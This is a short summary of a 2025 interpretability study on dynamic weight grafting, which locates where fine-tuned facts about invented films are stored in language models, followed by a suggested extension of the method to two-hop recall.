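In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on new facts, mostly about which actors appeared together in invented films. They then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights switched on only at selected tokens. With those weights at the first actor's name and the last token, the models recalled the facts nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned ones. With the weights everywhere except those two places, they recalled almost nothing. In some cases one of the two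 places was enough alone, so a new fact can have more than one location.

They also tried to separate knowledge of the facts from knowledge of the task. They trained one model on the film facts and another on similar sentences that didn't teach the tested facts. In Gemma and Llama 3, they copied weights from the first model into the second at the last token. Copying only the MLP layers and attention's output matrix worked nearly as well as copying all the attention and MLP weights. The remaining attention weights, which determine what the last token reads, mattered little once the model had learned the task.

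This method comes closer than activation patching to separating storage from use, but it applies to facts learned in fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues tested it only on single-hop recall. Researchers could extend it to two-hop questions by fine-tuning a model on the second fact, then switching on the new weights only at the description token or only at the last token. This would show which position needs the new weights when the prompt doesn't name the fact's subject.
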